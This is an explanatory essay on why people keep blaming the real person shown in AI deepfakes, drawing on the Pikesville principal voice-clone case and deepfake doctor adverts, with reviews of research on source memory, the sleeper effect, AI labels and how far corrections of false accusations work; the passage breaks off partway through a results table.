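# Why people blame the person impersonated by AI, and what provenance signals can change

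## What AI impersonation is and what it means to blame the person impersonated

AI impersonation is AI-made audio, video, images or text that presents a real person as saying or doing something they did not say or do. The best-known form is the deepfake, a realistic recording or image made or altered with AI. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) traces the word to the username of a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces onto actors in pornographic films. That took some skill at the time, but now anyone with an internet connection can clone a voice from a short recording.

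People often get angry at the person whose face or voice a fake uses, even though the obvious culprit is whoever made it. This is sometimes because they think the recording is genuine, but they can also have other reasons, which can persist after they learn it is fake.

### A recording in Pikesville

On January 17, 2024, a recording began to circulate online. It sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, talking in private. The voice complained about "these dumbasses here every day" and about "ungrateful black kids". The Jewish news agency JTA reported that the voice also threatened to "join the other side" if one more Jew in the community complained. Pikesville has large Black and Jewish populations.

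The maker had emailed the clip to two teachers under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording", and about half an hour later it was on social media. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) reported these details for the Baltimore Banner in *'Life will never be the same'*, from the statement of facts a prosecutor read in court. An Instagram account with 261,000 followers posted the clip. The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that one version was heading for two million views within hours.

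Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never said the words and believed someone had made the clip with AI. He suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whose contract he did not plan to renew. But when a Banner reporter published the union's explanation that the clip was an AI fake, many readers took it for an excuse and grew angrier. The school system removed Eiswert from his post and put him on paid leave. Callers flooded the school's front desk, strangers threatened his life, and police patrolled his home, as Newsday reported.

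In April 2024 the county police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", and police charged Darien. A forensic expert, Catalin Grigoras, had found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had then added background noise to make the clip more convincing. Detectives needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. They learned that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023.

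Eiswert did not go back to Pikesville High. He became principal of a middle school elsewhere in the county, and in January 2025 he sued Darien and the school system, accusing the system of refusing to correct the record. The parties settled later that year, but The Banner could not obtain the terms.

Darien entered an Alford plea in April 2025. He did not admit guilt but conceded that prosecutors could prove their case. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail for disturbing school operations, so the law punished him for the uproar at the school and not for impersonating its principal. A bill to ban AI impersonation failed in the Maryland legislature that year. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in a separate case for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

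At the 2025 sentencing, county judge Jan Marshall Alexander said it was clear that Eiswert had not made the recording, but that a "good section of the community" would always see him differently, "whether it's deserved or not".

### A doctor in Montreal, 2026

Dr F. Marquis runs the intensive care unit at Maisonneuve-Rosemont Hospital in Montreal and became well known in Quebec for giving medical advice during the pandemic. *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026), a September report on the Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网, describes fake adverts in which he appears to talk about joint pain and recommend supplements. Others show him selling cancer treatments and attacking the drug industry. Marquis doesn't use social media, and learned of the videos because people kept phoning to tell him about them. Then a man who had paid for one of the products and received nothing came to the intensive care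 unit to demand his money back. Marquis felt sorry for him but was glad he hadn't received the product.

In the earlier Pikesville case, an insider with a grudge made the fake, and the victim could name him within a day. Marquis, by contrast, has complained to Quebec's medical regulator and to the Montreal police, and says he can do almost nothing beyond speaking out. Pelley (2026) reported in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that Canadian doctors still have no clear way to get videos that impersonate them taken down. In Taiwan, scammers have used the heads of major hospitals and departments in the same way, and Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes the doctors' fight against the adverts as exhausting and seemingly endless.

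The motive is different too. Darien wanted to ruin Eiswert's reputation, whereas the people behind the Marquis adverts want to use the reputation of the man they impersonate, and any damage to it is a side effect. They benefit from him looking trustworthy, at least until customers notice that their orders haven't arrived.

### The parties

Besides the person impersonated, at least four parties could be held responsible for a fake. The most obvious is whoever created it or had it created. Another is the people who share it. Alfie Malone, a part-time postman and podcaster in Baltimore, told the BBC that he had compared the Pikesville clip with genuine recordings of Eiswert, found that they sounded the same, and re-shared it. The activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's firing in front of nearly a million followers on X and conceded after the charges that he had been fooled, according to NDTV.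 Both men spread a falsehood without knowing it, though Malone had at least tried to check.

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how much of the wrong lies in making a fake and how much in spreading it. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) locates most of the harm in distribution, because a person who generates an image knows that it is artificial. Kirkpatrick argues that making a deepfake can already be a wrong, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. On this view, people have an interest in being the sole origin of the acts that others attribute to them, and the maker violates that interest. The test case is a pornographic deepfake that nobody else will ever see and that its subject can never find out about. Kirkpatrick admits that some readers will see nothing worse in this than a sexual fantasy, and calls the disagreement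 a stalemate of intuitions. The dispute matters little in a case like Pikesville, where Darien both made the clip and emailed it out.

The platform is the service that carries the fake and may take money for doing so. In May 2026 a Facebook advert showed Divya Perumal, a New Zealand eye doctor, promoting a bogus cure for glaucoma and dementia. Her report to Meta had no effect because the form asked for the address of a post, which the paid advert did not have, according to the SmarterArticles blog article *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026). Full Fact's *Revealed* reports that TikTok left up a deepfake of a British professor until it had more than 365,000 views, and blamed a moderation error when fact-checkers asked why.

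The last party is the developer of the tool. In Pennsylvania, 13 students and 18 of their parents are suing Lancaster Country Day School and up to ten AI companies they have not yet been able to identify. They allege that two boys used the companies' image generators to make about 350 sexually explicit deepfakes of at least 59 girls. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises the latest complaint, which the families filed in November 2026. The court has made no findings on the complaint, so it is still undecided whether a developer owes anything to the people in such images.

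In both of these American lawsuits, the victims also made claims against an institution that had neither made nor shared the fake. Eiswert accused the school system of hiring Darien without proper checks. The Lancaster families say that their school failed to act on a tip in 2023, and the school has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it met its legal duties, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). An employer or a school is probably easier to find, and better able to pay, than whoever made the fake.

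### Four things that "blame" can mean

If a pollster had asked people in Pikesville in the summer of 2024, "How much do you blame Eric Eiswert?", the answers would have been nearly useless, because the question combines at least four different judgments.

One is the belief that the person did it. Malone told the BBC, months after the police had exposed the clip, that he had spoken to a friend that day who still didn't know it was AI-generated. That friend may well have blamed Eiswert, which would be an ordinary reaction to a principal the friend believed had said those things. The friend's mistake would be factual. A study would measure this belief by asking people, "How likely is it that this man spoke these words?", asking again after telling them the clip is fake, and ideally asking once more some weeks later.

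A different judgment is to think worse of the person while knowing that the recording is fake. Sharon, who was visiting a house opposite the school, talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the clip were real. When her husband reminded her that it was not, she agreed that she had later learned it was AI-generated, but said she was still angry about it. This suggests she may have made such a judgment but doesn't establish it, because she seems to have slipped back into believing the clip until her husband spoke up, and her remaining anger may have been at the words or at whoever faked them, not at Eiswert. The reporter also says she often hears people who have fallen for false stories reason that "even if it’s not real, it’s what I think they think." Someone who reasons like this accepts the correction but keeps the low opinion, having treated the fake as a fair guess at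 the man's character.

Researchers studying this judgment first have to ask people whether they accept that the clip is fake. They can then ask those who do how much they trust the principal, and compare their answers with those of people who never heard the clip. Without that comparison, a low score might only mean that people have little trust in school principals in general.

People can also fault someone for having been impersonated at all. In the commentary *Boards aren't ready for the AI age*, Richardson (2026), a crisis adviser at a law firm, warns that every keynote, podcast and earnings call by a chief executive is potential training data for an attacker. An annoyed shareholder could easily turn that warning into a complaint that the executive should have kept a lower profile. But keeping quiet online would not have protected the victims in the two cases above, since Marquis was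 on no social media and Darien cloned Eiswert's voice from a conversation in a private office. A study would ask, "How responsible is this person for the fact that someone was able to fake them?", and would vary how much the person had posted, to see whether people punish visibility as they sometimes punish other victims for supposed carelessness.

The remaining judgment is liability, the belief that the person impersonated should compensate others for what they lost through the fake. The man in the intensive care unit wanted a refund from Marquis, but it is hard to know why. If he still thought that Marquis had sold him the product, he was making the same factual mistake as Malone's friend, and his demand followed from it. If he knew the advert was fake and still thought Marquis owed him the money, perhaps for not warning the public loudly enough, that would be a much stranger and more interesting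 result.

The same question comes up inside companies. Richardson describes a British energy executive who wired $243,000 in 2019 after a cloned voice that sounded like the chief executive's told him to by phone. A study could tell participants that the voice was fake and then ask them to divide the loss among the chief executive, the employee who paid, the person who made the fake, the bank and the developer of the cloning tool.

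### Provenance signals and the state of the evidence

The police announcement came three months after the Pikesville clip appeared, and the big social media companies act on AI fakes only once someone can prove they are fake. Technology companies hope to shorten that wait with provenance signals, which are marks or records that show a viewer or a machine how an item was made or where it came from. Content credentials are cryptographically signed records of how people and software made and edited a file, attached to the file under a technical standard called C2PA. A watermark is a pattern hidden in an AI tool's output that a matching detector can find. A platform label is a notice, such as "AI-generated", that a social media service shows next to a post.

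All of these concern the item, not the person in it. They bear most directly on whether Eiswert spoke the words, and it is far from clear that the right label would have changed Sharon's feelings or led the angry customer to go somewhere other than the intensive care unit. Researchers have good evidence on whether people believe a fake, and a fair amount on whether they think worse of the person after learning the truth. They have much less on whether people fault the person for being impersonated or would make that person pay. The claim that audiences blame the victims of deepfakes is therefore much better supported on belief and reputation than on fault and money.

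## How viewers work out, and later forget, who a statement came from

Sharon seems to have remembered the Pikesville recording but forgotten that it was AI-generated until her husband reminded her. She hadn't rejected the correction. Psychologists have studied slips like this since the 1940s, mostly with printed messages. Their experiments explain fairly well why viewers take a fake for the real words of the person shown, but less well why the same viewers may do so again after hearing the truth.

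### Source monitoring

Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory or a piece of information came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most memory researchers still use. On this framework, people have to infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, because the origin isn't attached to it.

People work out where a memory came from mainly by its perceptual detail (such as the sound of a voice or the colour of a coat), its context (the place and time), the feelings that come back with it, and traces of their own thinking at the time, such as the effort of working something out. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether you took your medicine or only thought about taking it. Someone who remembers the taste of the pill probably took it, while someone who mostly remembers deciding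 to take it may not have.

People usually judge who said something quickly, without noticing that they are doing it. Sometimes they stop and check, for example by asking themselves whether they could have been in the room. This catches some errors but misses plenty. People retell a joke to the person they heard it from, or take somebody else's idea for their own. Mistakes are more likely when the possible sources resemble each other, because the memory then fits both. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of people who misremember which of their own work they made with AI, also notes that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. Someone who feels sure they heard the principal say it is not much more likely to be right than someone with doubts.

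### A copied face or voice

Viewers rarely have to think about who is speaking in a video. They recognise the face and the voice, which until recently were excellent evidence. A cloned voice gives listeners the same evidence, so they identify the speaker as they always do and get the wrong answer without having been careless.

Deliberate checking doesn't help much if it relies on the same evidence. Before sharing the Pikesville clip, the podcaster Alfie Malone compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert, which is more than most people would do. But he was comparing voices, which cloning software is built to copy. A better check would use something the maker can't imitate, such as the knowledge that Dr Marquis doesn't use social media, or that Eiswert was about to let his athletic director's contract lapse. Very few of the people who heard either fake knew these things.

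The listeners also had nothing to lead them to Darien. His voice wasn't in the clip, and it took a forensic expert to find the traces of AI. The public learned his name from the police three months later. So a Pikesville parent trying to remember who was behind the recording can draw on a memory of hearing Eiswert's voice say something vile and a memory of reading Darien's name in the news. By the standards people normally use, the memory of the voice is much better evidence.

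There is little evidence that deepfakes are far better than older kinds of lie at creating false memories. In a 2023 experiment at University College Cork, nearly 440 people watched deepfaked clips from film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. About half then claimed to remember the films coming out, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. Written descriptions of the same films worked just as well. The lead author, Gillian Murphy, did not find the results especially concerning, though she allowed that deepfakes might be more effective if they went viral or stayed in people's memory for longer.

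There is more reason to think that video affects belief than that it affects memory. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of the experiments so far, cites two in which participants found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text, or as text with a photograph. These findings are compatible with the memory results. A false claim about a film remake is harmless and plausible, so a paragraph of text may be enough to mislead people. A claim that a respected principal insulted children is much less plausible, so hearing it in his own voice probably matters more. No experiment in the review settles this.

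### Do people believe first and doubt later?

A label saying that a clip is fake gives viewers a reason to discount it. How well the label works depends partly on whether people can understand a claim without believing it. Descartes thought that people can understand a claim first and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

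The psychologist Daniel Gilbert saw a way to test this. If rejecting a statement takes an extra step, distracted people should often fail to take it, and so believe falsehoods without a matching tendency to disbelieve truths. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert, Krull and Malone showed people unfamiliar statements and told them which were true and which were false. The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that interrupting people made little difference to how well they later identified the true statements (58% correct, against 55% without an interruption), but reduced their accuracy on the false ones from 55% to 35%.

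The better-known experiment is in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone. Participants read two crime reports aloud as the text moved across a screen. They knew that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other sound milder. Half the participants also watched for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read. Everyone then recommended a prison term of 0 to 20 years for each criminal.

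Readers with no extra task gave prison terms averaging 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it, a difference of one year. For readers who were also hunting for 5s, the averages were 11.15 and 5.83 years, a difference of more than five years.

The criminals in this experiment were in roughly the position of the person impersonated, since strangers judged them partly on material clearly marked as false. But the red text described what the criminal had done, whereas a deepfake appears to show the person doing it. Gilbert's readers also knew in advance what the colours meant, while someone scrolling through a feed gets a small notice they weren't looking for. If anything, I expect both differences to make matters worse for the person in a deepfake.

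Gilbert's explanation has held up less well than his basic result. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov argued in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that people can hold off believing a claim while they take it in. Other researchers found that distraction, which is central to Gilbert's account, made no difference. The most direct challenge is *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), which repeated the crime-report study in French. In its first experiment, 74 students listened to the reports, with one actor reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*. Students judged the criminal about half a standard deviation more harshly when the false statements made his crime seem worse, whether or not they were counting verbs.

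The second experiment closely copied Gilbert's, with text on a screen and digits to watch for, and distraction again had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence against him, because the experiment had only 43 participants and the distracted ones got only 18% of the digit trials right, so some of them may have largely ignored the digits. The false statements also swayed the distracted group somewhat more (1.35 standard deviations, against 1.00), as Gilbert would predict. The verb-counting experiment is a better test, because those students caught roughly 70% of the verbs and their memory was worse as a result.

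Two further experiments addressed possible flaws in the method. The bias survived when the reports contained as many false statements as true ones. It shrank a lot when people read the statements as a list of separate sentences rather than as a story, which a deepfake resembles much more closely. Many of the studies that found little or no bias had used such lists.

Both camps agree that people who know a statement is false can still be swayed by it. If Gilbert is right, a viewer who pays attention to the label is fairly safe, but Pantazi and colleagues found that even undistracted students misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse, which suggests that attention isn't enough. Students who made more of these mistakes were more swayed in judging the criminals, but the correlations were modest (0.36 and 0.30). So bad memory probably isn't the whole explanation, and some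 students may have held a statement against a man while remembering that it was false.

### The sleeper effect

Those students answered the memory questions within minutes. Over days and weeks, a different problem can arise, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Someone hears a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, and isn't persuaded, but some weeks later finds the message more convincing than at first.

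Carl Hovland and his colleagues noticed the effect during the Second World War, when they tested American soldiers on an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland first thought the men had forgotten who made the film. But in later experiments people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked, so he proposed instead that people remember both the message and the source, but the link between them weakens, and the message comes to mind without the source. This fits Sharon fairly well, since she knew the clip was AI-generated and only needed a reminder.

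The sleeper effect was so hard to reproduce that some reviewers in the 1970s advised giving up on it. In 16 experiments and a replication of an earlier study, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) produced it reliably when people noted the message's important arguments, received the discounting cue after the message, and then immediately rated how far they trusted the communicator. They proposed that the message and the cue work like two opposing messages, and that the cue's influence fades faster when it comes second.

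*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found that people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time by an average of only 0.08 or 0.09 of a standard deviation. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about two points. Results varied widely, and the average may understate the effect in the conditions that matter here, because most studies gave the cue before the message and the increase was larger when the cue came afterwards. The increase was also larger when both the message and the cue had a strong initial effect, and when people had the ability or motivation to think about the message.

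A 1978 experiment by Gruder and colleagues, included in the meta-analysis, shows why a disclaimer's initial effect matters. One group read a message in favour of a four-day working week, followed by a disclaimer that at first cancelled the message's effect almost entirely. Agreement then rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Another group read a message about banning left turns at red lights, which remained fairly persuasive despite the disclaimer, and agreement did not rise. So the people most likely to drift back towards believing a fake may be those who took the correction seriously, because the others' belief in it never fell much.

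*The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) gives a likely reason why order matters. People build a mental picture of events as they learn about them, and can take a source's unreliability into account if they know about it early on. If they find out late, they have already built the picture, and the fact about the source becomes a separate memory, only temporarily connected to it. In Pikesville, people had three months to build their picture of Eiswert before the police announced that the recording was a fake.

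These findings may not apply to deepfakes. The average study in the meta-analysis dates from 1979 and had 27 people in its discounting-cue group, too few to detect a small effect. Nearly all the messages were written texts, and most concerned issues of little immediate consequence to the students who read them. More recent experiments, described in PsyPost's *shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, found a similar pattern, though. Sensational wording in a headline made readers more sceptical at first, but this extra scepticism had gone two weeks later, even when they had read a full article with the headline.

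### Warnings after two weeks

If the order of warning and message matters, platforms should put the warning first. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested this in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, after noting that the meta-analysis found no significant sleeper effect when the cue came before the message. They showed American participants 15 news headlines with pictures, three of which they had made up. One group saw a warning that covered each fake headline until they clicked through it. Another saw the warning in a box under the headline. A third learned that the story was false only after rating its accuracy. At the end of the survey, the researchers reminded everyone that the headlines marked false were made up.

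The warnings worked well at first. On a five-point accuracy scale, people who saw the warning first rated the fakes lower than people who had not yet been warned, by 1.28 points when the story suited their own party and 0.73 points when it didn't. Two weeks later, 418 people completed a second survey and saw the same fakes without warnings. The group that had seen the warning first now believed the fakes about as much as the group that had learned the truth afterwards, and only slightly less than the group that had seen a box under the headline. When asked to mark each story true or false, participants marked an average of 1.36 of the three fakes as true, compared with the 1.5 expected from random guessing.

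This looks like the sleeper effect, but simple forgetting may explain some of it. Only 40% of participants remembered seeing the fake headlines in the first survey, while 24% were unsure and 36% did not remember them. Someone who has forgotten the whole episode reads a plausible headline as if it were new. Remembering the headline did not protect people, though. In the group that saw the warning first, the more confident people were that they had seen a headline before, the more they believed it. They may have mistaken familiarity for a sign of truth.

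One in five participants also claimed to have come across at least one of the fake stories outside the survey, which was impossible. They had mistaken a memory of the experiment for one from outside it, a source-monitoring error of the kind Johnson and her colleagues described. Their belief in the stories rose more than other participants' did.

Grady and colleagues gave every group a warning at some point, so they couldn't measure how much effect the warnings still had after two weeks. They also didn't ask whether people remembered the warning, as opposed to the headline, and they suggest future studies should.

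### Do people remember AI labels?

Hardly any studies seem to have tested this for AI labels either, at least over more than a few minutes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closest. Participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and at the end of the same survey they were asked what they had seen beforehand. Of those who had seen a label saying the chatbot was an AI, 97.8% remembered the label, while 79.1% of those who had seen a notice that it was trying to persuade them remembered the notice.

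In the group that had seen no label, 29.5% "remembered" one. Nearly everyone in that group knew they had been talking to an AI, so they may have inferred, without noticing, that there must have been a label. This fits the framework, in which people work out a plausible past from what they know. With a deepfake, the same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the clip looks and sounds like the principal. Someone with a hazy memory of it might well conclude that there was no label.

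### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a mother scrolling through her phone on Monday evening sees a clip of her children's headteacher calling the parents idiots, with a small "AI-generated" label under it. No experiment has followed a viewer through exactly this situation over a week, so the account below combines findings from different studies.

She recognises the headteacher's face and voice at once but probably reads the label a moment later, if at all, even though it is on the same screen.

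If she does read the label, she will very probably accept it. When Gallegos and colleagues put an AI label on political messages, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), 94.6% of readers believed that an AI had written them. But in the experiments in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), warning viewers that a video accusing someone of a crime was fake only partly reduced its effect on how guilty they thought the accused was. So on Monday night she probably knows that the clip is fake and likes the headteacher a little less anyway. She remembers the insult, his voice, her own annoyance and, for now, the label. The label doesn't name the clip's maker, so she has nothing about the maker to forget.

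Between Tuesday and Thursday, she probably first forgets details such as which app she was using and what the label looked like. The label resembled those on other posts she saw that week, and people are bad at telling similar sources apart. She is more likely to remember the insult because it is unusual and about someone she knows. If a friend sends her the same clip without the label on Wednesday, it will feel familiar, and judging by Grady's participants, this could make her more inclined to believe it.

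On Friday, another parent at the school gate mentions the headteacher, and the viewer remembers him calling the parents idiots. The memory has a voice, a face and a feeling, as a memory of a genuine recording would, and a quick judgment relies only on these. The label has none of them, and nothing in the conversation reminds her of it. She may repeat the story as fact to the other parent, who never saw the label and so has no reason to doubt it.

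She might do better than this, because a warning can last longer than four days. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) cites earlier work in which a message preparing people for misinformation had not weakened significantly after a week, and reports that reminders aimed at memory make the protection last longer. But those messages explain how people will try to mislead the reader, which is much more memorable than two words under a video. Even so, if someone at the gate asked her directly whether the clip was real, she would probably remember the label, just as Hovland's participants could still name the source they distrusted.

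She might then take the story back and still feel that the headteacher is the sort of man who would say such a thing. People often keep using information after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In her case, this would harm the headteacher.

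## Why a retracted accusation can still count against the accused

Psychologists first studied the continued influence effect with a story about a fire, and results with that story are fairly consistent. But when the falsehood is an accusation against a person, some experiments find lasting damage, while others find that people drop the accusation completely.

### The warehouse fire

The effect got its name from a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, who adapted the story they used from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Students read a booklet of short reports, one to a page, about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. A police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later reports describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after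 breathing toxic fumes. Near the end, the investigator sends a second message saying that the closet was empty before the fire.

The students could not turn back to earlier pages. They wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered a questionnaire. Some questions tested their memory for facts, and ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two were about whether they had noticed any correction or contradiction.

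*Memory and Discredited Information*, a conference paper by Johnson and Seifert (1992), reports an experiment of this design with 64 students. Students who read from the start that the closet was empty gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with a fire caused by carelessly stored materials. Students who read about the paint and gas, and then read the correction seven pages later, gave an average of 3.5, even though all of them recalled the correction.

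Another group read the correction on the very next page, before any mention of smoke or explosions, and gave 4.0 such answers, which was not significantly different from 3.5. This group had almost no time to draw conclusions from the false claim before the correction came, so the problem can't just be that people fail to track down all of those conclusions once they learn the truth. The group must have brought the paint and gas back in later, to explain things they read about after learning that the closet was empty.

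The effect is real but probably smaller than the early work suggested. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated the 1994 experiment online in French with 44 people. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the false report gave, on average, 21.7 of their 60 points to the answers based on it, compared with 15.8 among those who hadn't. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the original. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

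Laurent and colleagues also discuss a less successful attempt, by Connor Desai and Reimers in 2019. The control group read the correction but not the false report. The correction mentioned the cans and cylinders in order to deny them, and this group referred to the paint and gas as often as the people who had read the false report. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the denial alone had given people the idea. Laurent and colleagues point out that people may think of flammable materials without prompting, and that the correction may simply have worked. A third group that never read about paint or gas would have helped to decide between these explanations.

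### A gap in the story, or a failure to remember

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect, and both could be partly right.

According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental picture of the fire in which the paint and gas cause the explosions and toxic fumes. Without the paint and gas, those events have no cause. People dislike gaps in a story, so they often keep a complete explanation that they know contains an error rather than accept a correct one that explains little.

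According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the claim and its retraction. A question about explosions automatically reminds them of the gas cylinders, but remembering that there weren't any takes deliberate effort, which people don't always make.

Nearly all of Johnson and Seifert's students remembered the correction when asked about it at the end of the questionnaire, but that doesn't show that it had come to mind some minutes earlier, when they were thinking about explosions. The retrieval account could therefore still be right. There is also evidence for it, because the effect is stronger when the false claim is more familiar and when people remember the retraction less well.

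The two accounts make different predictions. If a false claim persists because retracting it leaves a gap in the story, it should persist only when it explains something, and a correction should work much better when it supplies another explanation. If the claim persists because people fail to recall the retraction, its role in the story should matter less than how easily it comes to mind, and anything that reminds people of the retraction at the right moment should help.

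*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) tested whether merely mentioning flammable materials leads readers to use them to explain a fire. Sixty-one students read versions of the fire story. In one, paint and gas cylinders were only on sale in a shop across the street. These students gave an average of 1.13 answers based on the paint and gas, even though 80% could say what the shop sold when asked. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.40 such answers after a correction and 3.88 without one. The correction therefore made very little difference, and remembering the materials had very little effect unless they explained the fire.

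*The continued influence effect and situation models*, a recent paper, compares the two accounts most directly. Its 435 participants read about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. One report blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and a later one said there was no evidence against the company. Each report came from either a journalist or a blogger, and readers would tend to trust only the journalist. Some participants learned the source just before reading each report, and others only afterwards.

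As mentioned in the discussion of late warnings, a source's credibility made a difference only for people who knew about it in advance. The others had the same information before they made their final judgments, which is hard to explain as a retrieval failure alone. The researchers also asked participants partway through how they understood the situation, and these answers accounted for most of the effect of credibility. The researchers add that model updating alone could not explain some of their other results.

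Neither account covers a simpler possibility, that some people don't believe the retraction. Earlier work found that the continued influence effect stays the same size when researchers leave out people who forgot the retraction, but is notably larger among people who say they don't believe it. In Pikesville, many readers took the union's statement that the clip was AI-generated for an excuse. Their disbelief is enough to explain why they stayed angry with Eiswert, without a theory of memory.

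### How much a correction removes

Researchers measure the success of a correction in two ways. They can compare people who saw a falsehood and its correction with people who saw only the falsehood, to see how much the correction helped. They can also compare the corrected group with people who never saw the falsehood, to see how much harm remains, which is what Eiswert would care about most.

*Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that false information shifted people's beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, a very large effect. Corrections moved beliefs back by 1.14 to 1.33, and the influence that remained was 0.75 to 1.06. The last two figures don't sum to the first because many experiments measured only one of them. A correction removed about two-fifths of the original effect if judged by how far beliefs moved back, and about two-thirds if judged by the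 influence that remained.

A later meta-analysis is much more encouraging. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people. The influence that remained after a correction averaged r = 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant (p = .045).

The two estimates of how much influence a false claim keeps after correction differ by a factor of roughly ten, and publication bias may explain some of the difference. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, plotted the results of published studies on scientific topics and found that some expected results seemed to be missing. Researchers who study corrections seem not to publish the ones that failed, and those who study persistence seem not to publish cases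 where little persisted. So the published literature probably exaggerates both how well corrections work and how much influence remains after them.

Chan and Albarracín were replying to critics of their earlier meta-analysis, which had concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average (0.11 standard deviations) combined the two measures. It counted a correction's benefit as positive and the remaining harm as negative, so a result near zero meant only that the two were about equal in size. Of the 52 papers they checked, Butler and colleagues counted 18 that had cited the result as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín accept only six of these. They defend the combined measure, but agree that corrections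 work and give the effect as 0.39 standard deviations.

I think Butler and colleagues are right about what matters most, because someone deciding whether to issue a correction needs to know what it will achieve, and they can't learn that from the combined number.

Corrections also work less well on falsehoods people meet in real life than on those invented for experiments. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reports an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the truth. The correlation was 0.48 for falsehoods that researchers had invented, 0.14 for those already in circulation, and 0.15 for politics. Experiments about a fictional warehouse or a fictional man are therefore likely to overstate how well corrections work in real life.

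### Do people forgive the accused?

An accusation against a person seems, if anything, more likely than a false report about a closet to keep influencing people after it is retracted, because it provokes anger and because people who have decided that someone is nasty tend to read the rest of his behaviour in that light. Older research also found that people given fake feedback on their own or someone else's performance at a task still believed some of it after the experimenter explained that it was fake, and that evidence a judge has ruled inadmissible still tends to affect juries.

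Participants in *Do False Allegations Persist?* (Ecker and Rodricks, 2020) read a list of things that a fictitious university student had done. Most were neutral, such as playing social tennis, but some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. Unexpectedly, after a retraction, the allegation had no detectable effect on how they rated his character or expected him to behave. The only hint of damage was in ratings of his face, and Ecker and Rodricks call this evidence tentative. It would be worth following up, since a deepfake shows the accused person's face.

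In 2024 Mickelberg, Ecker and colleagues added clues that supported an accusation, to try to make it harder to dismiss once retracted. For example, a man accused of an affair with his best friend's wife had also been seen with her in a hotel lobby. In four experiments they found that the retracted accusation had no continued influence. But participants had rated the man repeatedly as they read, and people who do this tend to give extra weight to what they read last, which here included the retraction.

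Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, therefore ran three more experiments in which participants rated the man only at the end. In each, about 300 Americans read 27 statements about "John", supposedly from four people who knew him. The thirteenth statement was an accusation, the fifteenth was a clue that fitted it, and the nineteenth was a blunt retraction, such as "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife". One group never saw the retraction, and another read a neutral statement in place of the accusation. Everyone then rated John's likability on an 11-item scale from 1 to 7.

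| Accusation | Lost likability, no retraction | Lost likability, after retraction | How well the clue explained the accusation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (not significant) | 4.94 |
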